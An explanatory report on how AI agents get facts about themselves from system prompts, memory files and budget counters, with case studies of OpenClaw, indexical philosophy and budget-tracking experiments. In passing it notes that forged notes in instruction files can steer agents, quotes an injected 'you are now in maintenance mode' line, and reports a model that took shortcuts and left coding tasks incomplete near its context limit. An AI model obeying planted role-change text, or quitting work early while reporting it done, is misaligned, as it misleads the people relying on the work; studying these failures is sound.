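# Can written self-descriptions give AI agents the self-knowledge they need?

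## What does an agent need to know about itself, and where is it kept?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools (execute a command, search the web, edit a file), see the results and act again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, sometimes for days at a stretch. An agent needs information about itself as well as its task, such as its role, the actions it can take, how much money remains and what it finished yesterday. Developers supply most of this in writing, through standing instructions, stored notes and status messages that the model reads with the rest of its input. Researchers and engineers differ on whether this practice can keep up as tasks grow longer, or whether an agent at some point needs a single connected picture of itself.

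### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Apart from some deliberate randomness, its output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and the text it has just received. The weights do not change during ordinary use, so a model that worked on a problem in the morning has no information about that work in the afternoon unless its input includes a record of it. Strands Agents' *Lesson 1*, a tutorial for developers, calls models "stateless" for this reason.

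An ordinary program around the model, the scaffold (many sources say "harness"), turns it into an agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes this layer as a control loop that determines what to inspect next, which tools to call and when to stop. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) goes through the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. The scaffold carries out every request, so the model itself never opens a file or contacts a server.

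Since the model keeps nothing between requests, the scaffold has to send the history again each time. In Codex, every request contains all the earlier messages, tool calls and results. OpenAI's interface also allows a request to refer back to an earlier response instead, but Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to suit customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. If every step adds about *k* tokens, the *n*-th request contains about *nk* tokens, and the first *n* requests together contain about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 1,000 tokens per step, the 200th request is 200,000 tokens long.

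Eventually this fills the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes how models recall information less accurately as the window fills, with a steeper decline in some models than in others. Scaffolds therefore replace the earlier part of a session with a summary (compaction), or start again with an empty window and a written handover (a context reset). Even agents that seem to run permanently work in a series of separate runs connected by saved records. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), such an agent is inactive most of the time. When an event wakes it, it does its work, saves information about what happened, and stops.

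### One agent over three days

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer assigns a coding agent to move its 112-table customer database from an old server to a new one between Monday and Wednesday.

Before the first message, the scaffold places a system prompt in the context window. This is text in which the developer states the agent's role, rules and circumstances, in this case that it is the migration agent, reports to the head of IT and may spend $400 on model calls. Next comes the tool list, which names and describes the actions the agent can take. This agent can use a command line, read from the old server, write to the new one, restore a table from backup and message staff. On Monday evening the agent writes its progress to a memory file, a stored text file that the scaffold loads into later sessions and that the agent can often edit. Tuesday's session starts with an empty context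 window, and the agent uses that file to resume the job.

All of this contains written self-description, meaning any text in the agent's input that states a fact about the agent, whoever wrote it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* itemizes a sample session of the coding agent Claude Code. About 7,850 tokens load before the user's request, which takes 45. The model wrote 680 of the 7,850 in earlier sessions, as notes to itself.

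A self-model is a representation of the agent's own abilities, limits, state or identity that it *uses to decide what to do*. A line in a file that never affects a decision is therefore a self-description but not part of a self-model. A learned self-model is one that training has put into the weights. An integrated self-model is one whose parts stay consistent, change together and affect every decision they are relevant to. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, uses "self-model" more narrowly, for capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty. It rates current agents' self-models in this sense as fragmentary, little more than a degree of confidence about a single step, and names a written register of capabilities as the external substitute.

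### Six kinds of fact

The retailer's agent needs at least the following.

| Kind of fact | In the example | How fast it changes | Who is in a position to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and identity | It is the migration agent, answers to the head of IT and runs on a particular model | Rarely, when someone reassigns it or swaps the model | The developer and the company that deploys it |
| Available tools | Command line, access to two servers, restore command, messages | Between sessions, sometimes within one | The scaffold |
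| Remaining resources | $190 of the $400; 70,000 tokens free in the window | With every call | The scaffold |
| Competence | Reliable at copying table structures, poor at noticing garbled accents in customers' names | With a new model, a new tool or a new sort of task | Nobody directly; whoever keeps a record of attempts can estimate it |
| State of the work | 71 tables copied, 68 of them checked | With every action | Anyone who inspects the two servers |
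| Past commitments | It told an accountant on Monday that the invoices table would stay untouched until she had closed the month | When the agent makes, keeps or gets released from a promise | The accountant, and the agent for as long as a record survives |

An agent's role is easy to describe in writing, because one paragraph can stay true for months. Models also seem to absorb this kind of fact well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Li and colleagues in which models understood their purpose well and were weakest at understanding what they can and cannot do.

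Tools and resources change faster, but a program can keep exact track of both. Bolin notes that the outside servers that supply tools to Codex can change their tool lists mid-conversation. Nous Research's *agent loop* describes the scaffold of an agent called Hermes. The scaffold counts the steps left in a budget shared by the main agent and its helper agents, and adds a warning to the text when the budget is nearly used up. A model might be able to estimate how full its own context window is without help, since the text is in its input, and in 2025 Anthropic advertised Claude Sonnet 4.5 as keeping track of its remaining tokens. But the model's input would not show how much of the budget its helpers had used unless the scaffold added that information.

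Unlike the other things an agent needs to know about itself, its competence can't be read off directly, and the evidence that the model is the best judge of it is weak. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own operating settings no more accurately than those of a comparable system. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) separates an agent's judgement about whether it needs outside help from what it then does. If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather, the agent should answer the first part from memory and call a tool only for the second. Across all the models in the study, self-assessment was much worse on tasks that depended on the model's internal abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence and adds that little is known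 about how memory and tools affect them. The weights do hold some relevant information, though. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes work by Ferrando and colleagues, who located internal features that separate familiar from unfamiliar names and found that altering them changed how often the model made things up.

The last two rows look alike, but the agent can check only one of them against a server. If it doubts the note that 71 tables have moved, it can count the tables on the new server. It can't find the promise to the accountant by inspecting servers. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes a similar distinction in its rules for the notes Claude Code keeps. The agent skips what it can work out from the code, and saves deadlines and decisions that it cannot. Somebody still has to recognise such a fact on Monday, which is difficult because, as Anthropic's *The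 components of agent memory* (2026) points out, the agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

### Three places where a fact can take effect

To make Monday's promise hold on Tuesday morning, the retailer could rely on the model's training, a sentence in the context window, or a lock.

Training can give a model habits, such as being wary of irreversible commands and honouring agreements. These habits are stored in the weights, so the model brings them to every job without anyone writing them down. But the weights cannot hold a particular promise the agent has made. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a long review of agent design, points out that changing even one fact in a model requires retraining or some form of editing, which risks side effects elsewhere, and that a single set of weights serves millions of users with different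 histories. So the weights suit facts that are general and change slowly, such as a broad tendency to make one sort of error.

Text in the context window can carry nearly anything and takes effect at the next call, but the model may not follow it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting. AAIF's *Agent memory* observes that people use "memory" for conversation history, instruction files, searchable archives and saved workflow states. These fail in different ways, but they all outlast a single model call and can reach the agent later. Zhou and colleagues count memory stores as part of the harness. In terms of where a fact takes effect, however, they belong with text, because a memory file influences the model only once the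 scaffold has loaded it.

The lock is a rule that the scaffold enforces whatever the model outputs. The retailer could withhold write access to the invoices table until Tuesday night, so the agent could not change the table before then, whatever it had read or concluded. In Claude Code, developers can do this with permission settings or with hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends hooks for automation that must run the same way every time, such as blocking a command. Hook configuration is kept outside the main context, so it cannot be lost when compaction summarises that context.

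An enforced limit is reliable, but it covers only the actions somebody anticipated, and it doesn't help the agent plan around what it can't do. To plan, the agent needs the limit described in its context. Scaffolds therefore often put the same fact in two places, and the two versions can disagree. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the machine and also inserts a message that describes the restriction to the model. Bolin explains that the restriction does not extend to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An agent that took the message as a description of everything it could do would be wrong about its own abilities.

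### Two positions

Most of the facts in the table above originate outside the model: the developer has the job description, the scaffold has the meter, and the servers have the tables. That is one reason to put them in written text. Text takes little effort to write, anyone can inspect it, and corrections work at once. Zhou and colleagues explain why this helps with a theory from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising it on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. Their own example is a coding agent that must add a feature to a large body of code, run the tests and submit the change. Without help, the model has to keep track of the code's layout, the project's conventions and the progress of the work in a single fragile prompt. Project notes, written procedures and a scaffold that orders the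 steps make the problem easier for the same model. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changes like these, which left the model as it was.

The review is about agents in general and takes no position on integrated self-models, but its argument extends to them fairly naturally. If a line about the budget is enough for an agent, then a more capable agent is one that makes better use of that line, and rising capability creates little pressure towards a unified self-model inside the agent. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* provides fairly indirect support. In an internal test of multi-step search, memory files together with automatic clearing of stale tool results raised performance by 39% over the baseline. Clearing alone raised it by 29%, so most of the gain came from removing text. The figures also don't separate notes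 about the agent from notes about whatever it was searching for.

People who doubt that text is enough can accept nearly all of this. Their concern is how the facts are combined into a decision. On Wednesday afternoon the retailer's agent must decide whether to start copying the invoices. The promise has lapsed, provided the accountant closed the month on time. The budget is down to $30, and the copy should cost $25 if nothing goes wrong, but the agent has a record of garbling accented names. An administrator has also withdrawn the restore command. Each of these facts may be stated correctly in its own file, but no single one determines the decision. Something has to select the relevant facts, reconcile any that disagree and apply the result.

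Each of those steps can fail. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but picked six memory entries before it saw each task. The right rule reached the agent on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. On reconciling, Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, reports a study in which the facts changed over time. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two written rules that contradict each other. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) claims in its title that agents meant to improve themselves need their own capacity to assess and steer their learning.

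The doubters also expect the need to grow with the task, and a simple count gives some support for this. A set of *n* notes contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 45 pairs for ten notes and 4,950 for a hundred. Most pairs will be unrelated, so the number of actual conflicts is probably much lower. Still, the count suggests that nobody can write a rule in advance for every conflict.

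A defender of written self-descriptions could fairly reply that both experiments tested clumsy designs. A framework that chose its entries after seeing the task, or a memory that overwrote outdated facts, might have done much better. The remaining disagreement is about whether written procedures and scaffold code can also select, reconcile and apply the notes. For Wednesday's decision, perhaps they can, with a checklist such as "before any copy, check the budget, the promises, the tools and the error record". But someone had to foresee that decision to write the checklist, and a longer task brings more decisions that nobody foresaw. It is an open question whether a capable model can combine the relevant notes afresh each time, without a standing picture of itself, however long the task.

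## How does text about an agent become something it acts on?

Before an agent can combine its notes, the scaffold has to put them into the context window, and the model then has to act differently because of them. This process is easy to follow in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps most of its agents' self-descriptions in text files anyone can open. OpenClaw connects a model of the owner's choice to tools, stored memory, a scheduler and messaging apps such as Discord. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, describes the files in an appendix.

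### Assembling the input for one turn

Suppose the furniture retailer runs its migration agent on OpenClaw, and on Tuesday morning the head of IT sends a message asking how many tables are left. The message goes to the gateway, a permanently running program that passes each message to the right session. OpenClaw then writes a system prompt for this run. According to *System prompt*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, the prompt contains the agent's own files and short fixed sections on topics such as tools, safety and the working directory. Details that change often, such as the chat channel, go at the end so that a server can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning. The scaffold adds the conversation so far and the new message, then sends everything to the model.

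The agent's own files sit in a folder called the workspace. Shapira and colleagues describe how these files worked in the February 2026 version.

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits on behaviour | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, self-description and emoji | Every turn |
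| USER.md | Who the user is and how to address them | Every turn |
| TOOLS.md | Notes about local tools | Every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for periodic check-ins, every 30 minutes by default | Every turn, including ordinary ones |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting preferences, decisions and facts | Every turn in private sessions, never in group chats |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the first run, which sets up the other files | During set-up, after which the agent should delete it |
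| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day | When the agent opens them |

TOOLS.md has no effect on which tools the agent can use, so its description can also differ from the agent's real limits.

OpenClaw skips blank files and cuts off any file longer than 20,000 characters, unless the owner changes the limit. The current documentation also lists a limit of 60,000 characters for all the files together. A marker shows the model that text is missing, and the agent can choose to open the complete file, which stays on disk. Helper agents, which OpenClaw calls sub-agents, receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. If the promise to the accountant were in MEMORY.md, a helper copying tables would not receive it unless the main agent passed it on.

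The daily logs are less certain to reach the model than the other files. The scaffold inserts SOUL.md into the prompt automatically, but the agent reads yesterday's log only if it follows an instruction in AGENTS.md. The people running these agents have described this division inconsistently. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from the Northeastern University group behind the study, first explains that SOUL.md is already in the prompt when the model starts, then that the agent reads it as its first action because AGENTS.md tells it to. Details also change between versions. According to OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.6.9, the scaffold inserts the files on the first turn of a new session, rather than on every turn as the appendix describes. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, it now usually replaces the contents of MEMORY.md with a short note that points the model to a search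 tool.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, independently checked the layout by reading OpenClaw's source code and comparing disk images before and after each action. They found the persona, user profile and long-term memory in the workspace folder, and found that daily logs are created only when needed. Shapira and colleagues found that memory across sessions was "fairly unreliable" in practice.

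### Memory that stands still, and memory with a warning

Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that the scaffold for its Hermes agent copies MEMORY.md and USER.md into the system prompt when a session starts and does not update that copy during the session. If the agent saves a fact mid-session, the file on disk changes at once, but the prompt won't include the fact until the next session. The reason is again to reuse earlier computation.

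The agent still has access to the new fact, because the conversation it came from is still in the context window and the memory tool returns the live file. But the window can then contain two versions of the same fact. The retailer's agent might start on Tuesday with "71 tables copied" in its system prompt and by noon have a tool result showing 90. It would have to work out which figure was current.

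LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses a standard memory prompt that wraps stored notes in tags and warns the model that they may be outdated, incorrect or written by someone other than the current user. If the notes conflict with the user's message or with evidence the model has checked, the model should prefer the message or the evidence. In the same prompt, LangChain tells the model to save what users say about its role, such as "you are a web researcher". A role that a user assigns as an instruction in one session is therefore presented to the model in later sessions as a note that may be unreliable.

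OpenClaw presents AGENTS.md to the model as instructions to follow. That gives a note in the file more force, whether it is true or forged. Real OpenClaw agents have faced the danger this creates with forged notes.

### Five conditions

A sentence about an agent can influence what the agent does only if the sentence is in the context window and the model notices it, believes it, takes it to be about itself and applies it. The last four terms describe only behaviour here. A model notices a sentence if the sentence makes some difference to its output, and believes the sentence if it treats it as true. The steps need not happen in this order, but if any one fails, the text is useless. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the sentence would work about 77% of the time. The same text may also work on one run and fail on the next because, as Gruber and Hilgert point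 out, identical inputs to such an agent need not produce identical actions.

An agent may not have the text of its own earlier conversations. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent named Ash discussed its email problems with a researcher in a shared channel shortly after midnight. Eight hours later, the researcher asked in a private channel whether Ash remembered the conversation. Ash had no record of it, so the researcher had to paste in the transcript.

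In the midnight conversation, Ash seems not to have noticed that it had a second email tool. It spent more than half an hour reporting that its email was broken before it tried that tool, which worked. The published conversation doesn't show whether any file in Ash's prompt mentioned the tool, so there may have been no text about it for Ash to notice.

An agent can fail to believe its own notes because it follows a sensible precaution. Suppose the retailer's agent has a correct note that the invoices must stay untouched, and someone from the sales team wrongly tells it that the accountant has finished. If the agent follows LangChain's advice to prefer the user over its memory, it may go ahead with the copy.

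An agent can also have an instruction in its context and not apply it. OpenClaw agents can write their own next steps into HEARTBEAT.md and continue at the next check-in, but Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly ever did this. The agents kept asking people for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did so even though its owner had told it to act autonomously. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study, but the agents did no better after the researchers fixed the set-up.

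The remaining condition is that the model takes the text to be about itself. This is easy to overlook because human readers do it almost without effort. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it involves.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Each time Perry went round the aisle, the trail got thicker. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and straightened the sack in his own cart.

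Perry had believed from the beginning that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true and about him, yet he went looking for somebody else because of it. He stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". Words like "I", "you", "here" and "now" are indexicals, meaning that their reference depends on who uses them, when or where. Perry argues that "I" is essential in this case, because no other way of picking himself out explains why he stopped.

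The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why Perry stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains the indexical "I" again. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, believing that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well. A more detailed description has the same gap. He might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he'd still need to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have shaved and forgotten about it, in which case his belief that he was making a mess would be true even though the description was wrong.

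Perry might not realize that he is making the mess even if he saw himself. He imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the aisle, pointing, and saying truly that *he* is making a mess. This belief is about the right person, but Perry doesn't recognize himself, so he pushes his cart faster to catch the man.

Perry concludes that we have to separate what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it, and that the state explains their action. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same sort of state, and we expect all of them to look in their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in that state.

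The argument also applies to time. A professor knows all day that a meeting starts at noon, but he sits in his office at noon until he realises that it starts *now*. OpenClaw's agents face a version of this problem because its designers include the time zone in the prompt but leave out the current time, to keep the beginning of the prompt unchanged. An agent with a note that the invoices may move from noon on Tuesday therefore cannot tell from the prompt when noon arrives, and has to call a tool to find out the time. Perry also mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief states as before, including the one he would express as "I am a young man". A memory file that reads "currently copying table 72" can mislead a later session in the same way.

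Millikan (2021), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of a 1990 essay, disputes that the indexical is what matters. She agrees that Perry needs some special way of representing himself, but thinks it works like a private name, which always refers to the same person and is special only because it is connected to his abilities and intentions. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant. Both accept that a description can be true of the reader and still not guide the reader's actions until something links the two, and this matters more for the design of agents than their dispute does.

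### An agent that found its own code

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) report something like the mirror case in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools to list, read and write files, and ran it as an agent in the folder containing its own program. When they asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it listed the files, opened the main one and traced the template from there. They also asked it to find the program modelling an agent and predict the user's next query. It found a list of queries in the code and correctly returned the one after the query it was working on.

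It correctly answered questions about the agent in the files when they were worded in the third person, but failed when asked about itself. It did not seem to connect the code it was reading with itself. Nachkov and colleagues did not find this surprising, since it had no further training on such prompts. They mention that an agent could form the connection by observing which things in its environment respond to its own actions and labeling those "I", as Perry could have done by waving at the man in the mirror.

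This observation is qualitative, with no success rates, and the model was small even for 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger agents fail in this way. Still, it isolates the missing step fairly well. The agent could find the facts and reason about them, but it lacked the equivalent of "I am John Perry". A developer might have supplied that in one sentence, such as "You are the agent defined in main.py". OpenClaw now similarly tells its model where to find OpenClaw's documentation and source code, and to rely on them for questions about how OpenClaw works.

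### Does "you are" settle it?

A sentence beginning "You are" is the obvious way to write down the missing link, but it works only if the model already connects "you" with whatever produces the next output. Millikan points out that a reader must already know whom an indexical such as "I" picks out. She imagines a postcard with an illegible signature and the message "I am having a good time now". The reader can't tell from the word "I" who wrote it. In the same way, a model can't tell from the word "you" in a system prompt who is being addressed.

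Given that connection, "You are Ash" makes every note about Ash bear on what the model does next. But each of the agent's other names has to be linked to it too. Ash appeared on Discord as "kimi25bot" and had its own email address. Like the trail of sugar, a warning that kimi25bot was sending too many messages would seem to be about someone else, unless something in the prompt or the conversation tied that name to Ash.

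An agent can also make the opposite mistake and apply text to itself that isn't about it, since "you" can refer to anyone who reads it. If AGENTS.md contains "You report to the head of IT and may spend $400", a sub-agent that receives the file might treat the whole $400 as its own. Similarly, an agent that reads "you are now in maintenance mode" on a web page might take that as a description of itself.

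Stored notes can also contain reported speech. If a memory file records that the accountant wrote "You can start on Wednesday", the "you" is whoever she was writing to, perhaps the head of IT. Models from 2024 were poor at working out who such a "you" refers to. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, gave four of them multiple-choice questions about sentences that report what somebody said. Outside quotation marks, the models interpreted "I" correctly 99% of the time on average. With "you", they tended to choose the person the surrounding story made more likely, even though grammar alone determines the answer. Current models may well do better, but a note that names the people involved avoids the problem.

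Some text can guide an agent without referring to it. Millikan observes that a request such as "Close the door, please" guides the person who receives it without mentioning them. She suspects that people's intentions usually leave out the self too, because a person's intentions guide only that person's actions. An instruction such as "Check the budget before each copy" works the same way. The scaffold carries out whatever tool calls the model produces, so a model that responds to the instruction doesn't also have to consider whose budget check it is. This may be why so much of an agent's prompt can consist of commands. Facts such as "the migration agent garbles accented names" are harder to use, because the agent must first recognize that it is the one described and then work out what to do differently.

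### What the model must already have learned

Before a conversation reaches the model, software uses a chat template to convert it into a single stream of tokens, with markers showing which parts come from the system, the user and the assistant. A base model has only been trained to continue text, which does little to connect "you" in that stream with the model's own output. Given "You are the migration agent", it might continue with more of the job description. Instruction training teaches it to write the assistant's turns so that they fit what the earlier text says about "you". The assistant's role then works roughly like Millikan's private name, because the scaffold turns that role's words into actions.

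In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions about whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. To test whether a written description helps, they asked the questions with and without a short passage telling the model that it was a language model and should take this into account. Scores were mostly higher with the passage, though the best model of the time remained far below the human baseline on some tasks. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) notes that base models scored above chance on the dataset and instruction-trained models scored noticeably higher. Instruction-trained models can usually state that they are language models without being told, so the passage probably reminded them to use a fact they already had.

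Those models are long out of date, and later studies have tested the factors separately. Maczan compared eight small models before and after instruction training, using prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. The strength of self-reference, scored from 0 to 2, averaged 0.72 for the base models, 1.27 for the trained models given plain text, and 1.90 for the trained models given the chat template. The template also raised the share of answers with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 36% to 53%, and cut the share claiming feelings or experiences from 15% to 1%. So both the weights and the formatting affect what a model writes about itself. However, the study measured how models talk, and a model might describe itself differently without acting differently.

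Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether 25 open models could distinguish their own messages from others. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the marked source differed. In 13 models, the internal activity for the assistant message differed from that for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also correctly identify who had written the text, and no model without the internal difference could. When the researchers altered a few components of that activity, the models stopped saying they had written their own messages.

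They also devised a number-guessing game in which the writer of one message says they have chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message is its own, and guess if it is the user's. Nobody asks the model who wrote the message. In the five configurations that could play the game properly, altering the same components shifted which role the model took. This is an experimental version of Perry's point, because the wording stays the same while the model's action depends on whether it treats the message as its own.

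General ability doesn't seem to guarantee this, since the results had almost no relation to the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science. Qwen3.8-27B had the internal difference, while an earlier model with the same architecture, Qwen3.6-27B, did not. Li and colleagues conjecture that it develops when training rewards a model for telling its own records apart from everything else, as training in an agent scaffold might. It can also be fragile. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without written reasoning, removing an empty formatting block from its earlier messages lowered its probability of claiming them as its own from 0.79 to 0.10.

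Recognising one's own messages is different from understanding "you are". Twelve of the 25 models, all of them chat models, showed neither the internal difference nor the recognition. Following a simple role description probably requires less. A model can also know whom "you" refers to without having accurate information about that agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that deployed models lack self-knowledge and that nothing in their training selects for accurate self-models.

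The experiment also has an awkward implication for memory files, because the internal difference depends on the role marker, regardless of who wrote the text. When the retailer's agent writes a note on Monday, the note is part of an assistant message. On Tuesday the scaffold pastes it into the system prompt, where the marker assigns it to the system. If the results carry over to agents, the agent receives its own promise to the accountant marked as someone else's text, and only the note's wording and the surrounding instructions can connect the promise to the agent that has to keep it.

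## Does telling an agent its remaining budget help it pace its work?

A remaining budget should be one of the easiest facts to supply in writing. The scaffold has the exact figure, which the model can often only guess, and can update it at every step so that it stays current. A line such as "20 searches left" also works much like a command, because an agent can respond to it without first recognising itself in a description. Of the five conditions a self-description has to meet, the main one still in doubt is that the agent applies it.

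### A status line after every tool result

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Each agent could run searches and open web pages, with a limit on how often it could use each tool. In one version, the scaffold added a short status block, called the Budget Tracker, after every tool result. It listed the calls used and remaining. The other version had the same limits but no Budget Tracker.

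The experiments used three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three sets of questions. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer, the second set is similar but in Chinese, and the third has 200 expert-level questions that require a search. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp. Both figures varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so that gain is weak evidence by itself, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains in all nine combinations.

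The effect is clearer when the limits differ. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| Version | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

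With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent did about as well as it did without the tracker and with a limit of 100, and it cost 31.3% less to run. The saving wasn't closer to tenfold because the agent without the tracker left most of its 100 calls unused. When both versions had a limit of 10, the tracker increased both accuracy and cost.

Those unused calls are the main reason a larger budget helped so little. When the limit rose from 30 to 100, the agent without the tracker averaged only half a search more per question. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped when it seemed to have a good enough answer or to be stuck, even though its context window still had room. Without a count of its remaining searches, it had little reason to handle a dead end differently when it had 86 left than when it had none. With the tracker, the agent opened about 13 pages for every 100 searches,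 compared with fewer than 10 without it.

The tracker's opening prompt also gives the agent rules for different levels of budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused query and open one page at most. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of telling the agent its remaining budget from the effect of these rules.

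Liu and colleagues also built a fuller scaffold around the same count, in which the model keeps a plan as a checklist, tests each proposed answer against the question, and uses the number of remaining calls to decide whether to accept the answer, continue or start again. When the agent stopped at its first accepted answer, it scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, compared with 14.6% without the planning and checking. When it kept using its remaining calls after that, it scored 24.6%, but this took about 87 searches and $1.10 per question, roughly eleven times the cost of the plain agent. Procedures for using the budget therefore raised scores more than the status line did.

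The largest gain from the tracker came in programming. Liu and colleagues gave a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of solved problems from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls stayed at about 46. With a limit of 70, the share rose from 63.0% to 70.0%. The agent probably had the opposite problem from the one in web search. An agent that uses 46 of 50 calls on average must often run out before it finishes a repair, and seeing the count gives it a chance to finish in time.

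### How a token countdown works

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar commercial feature, in beta as of December 2026. It counts tokens instead of tool calls. The developer sets a token total for everything the model does in response to one user message, and Anthropic's server inserts a running countdown into the model's input. In the documentation's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a code repository for security problems over three requests.

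| Request | New tool output | Tokens the model generates | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5,000 | About 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | About 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | About 81,000 |

The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. It counts each token once, however often the scaffold resends it. This makes little difference in this short example, where the three requests contain about 20,820 tokens and the budget counts 19,000. But if each step added 1,000 new tokens, 200 requests would contain about 20 million tokens in total, and the budget would count only about 200,000. The countdown therefore measures how much new material the agent has produced and read, and is only a rough guide to what the developer pays.

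Even an exact count of remaining tokens can go wrong after compaction, when the server and the developer's program share the job of tracking it. If Anthropic's server summarises the history, it keeps track of what the agent used earlier in the same turn. If the developer's own program does the summarising, the server has no record of the tokens that were removed, so the developer has to supply the remaining figure. For instance, if the agent has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, the program should pass on 83,000. Otherwise, the countdown goes back to the full total and the agent receives a false statement about its own budget. If the program instead lowers the figure with every request while also resending the history, the server subtracts the same tokens again and the countdown runs too low.

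The task budget is also only advice. Anthropic warns that the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, enforces a limit by cutting off the model's output at a maximum for each request. Anthropic recommends using both. If a hard limit stopped the retailer's agent halfway through copying a table, the new server might hold an incomplete copy. A countdown gives the agent a chance to stop between tables and report which ones remain, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

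### When a count makes an agent stop too soon

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports a case in which awareness of a limit made an agent perform worse. In September 2025, Cognition adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. As the model approached the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and moved more quickly to finish the task. This was sometimes useful, but the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left.

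Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name need not imply that the model feels anything. An instruction at the start of the prompt did not fix the problem, but repeating it at the end helped. Cognition also switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. With this unexpected workaround, the model behaved normally.

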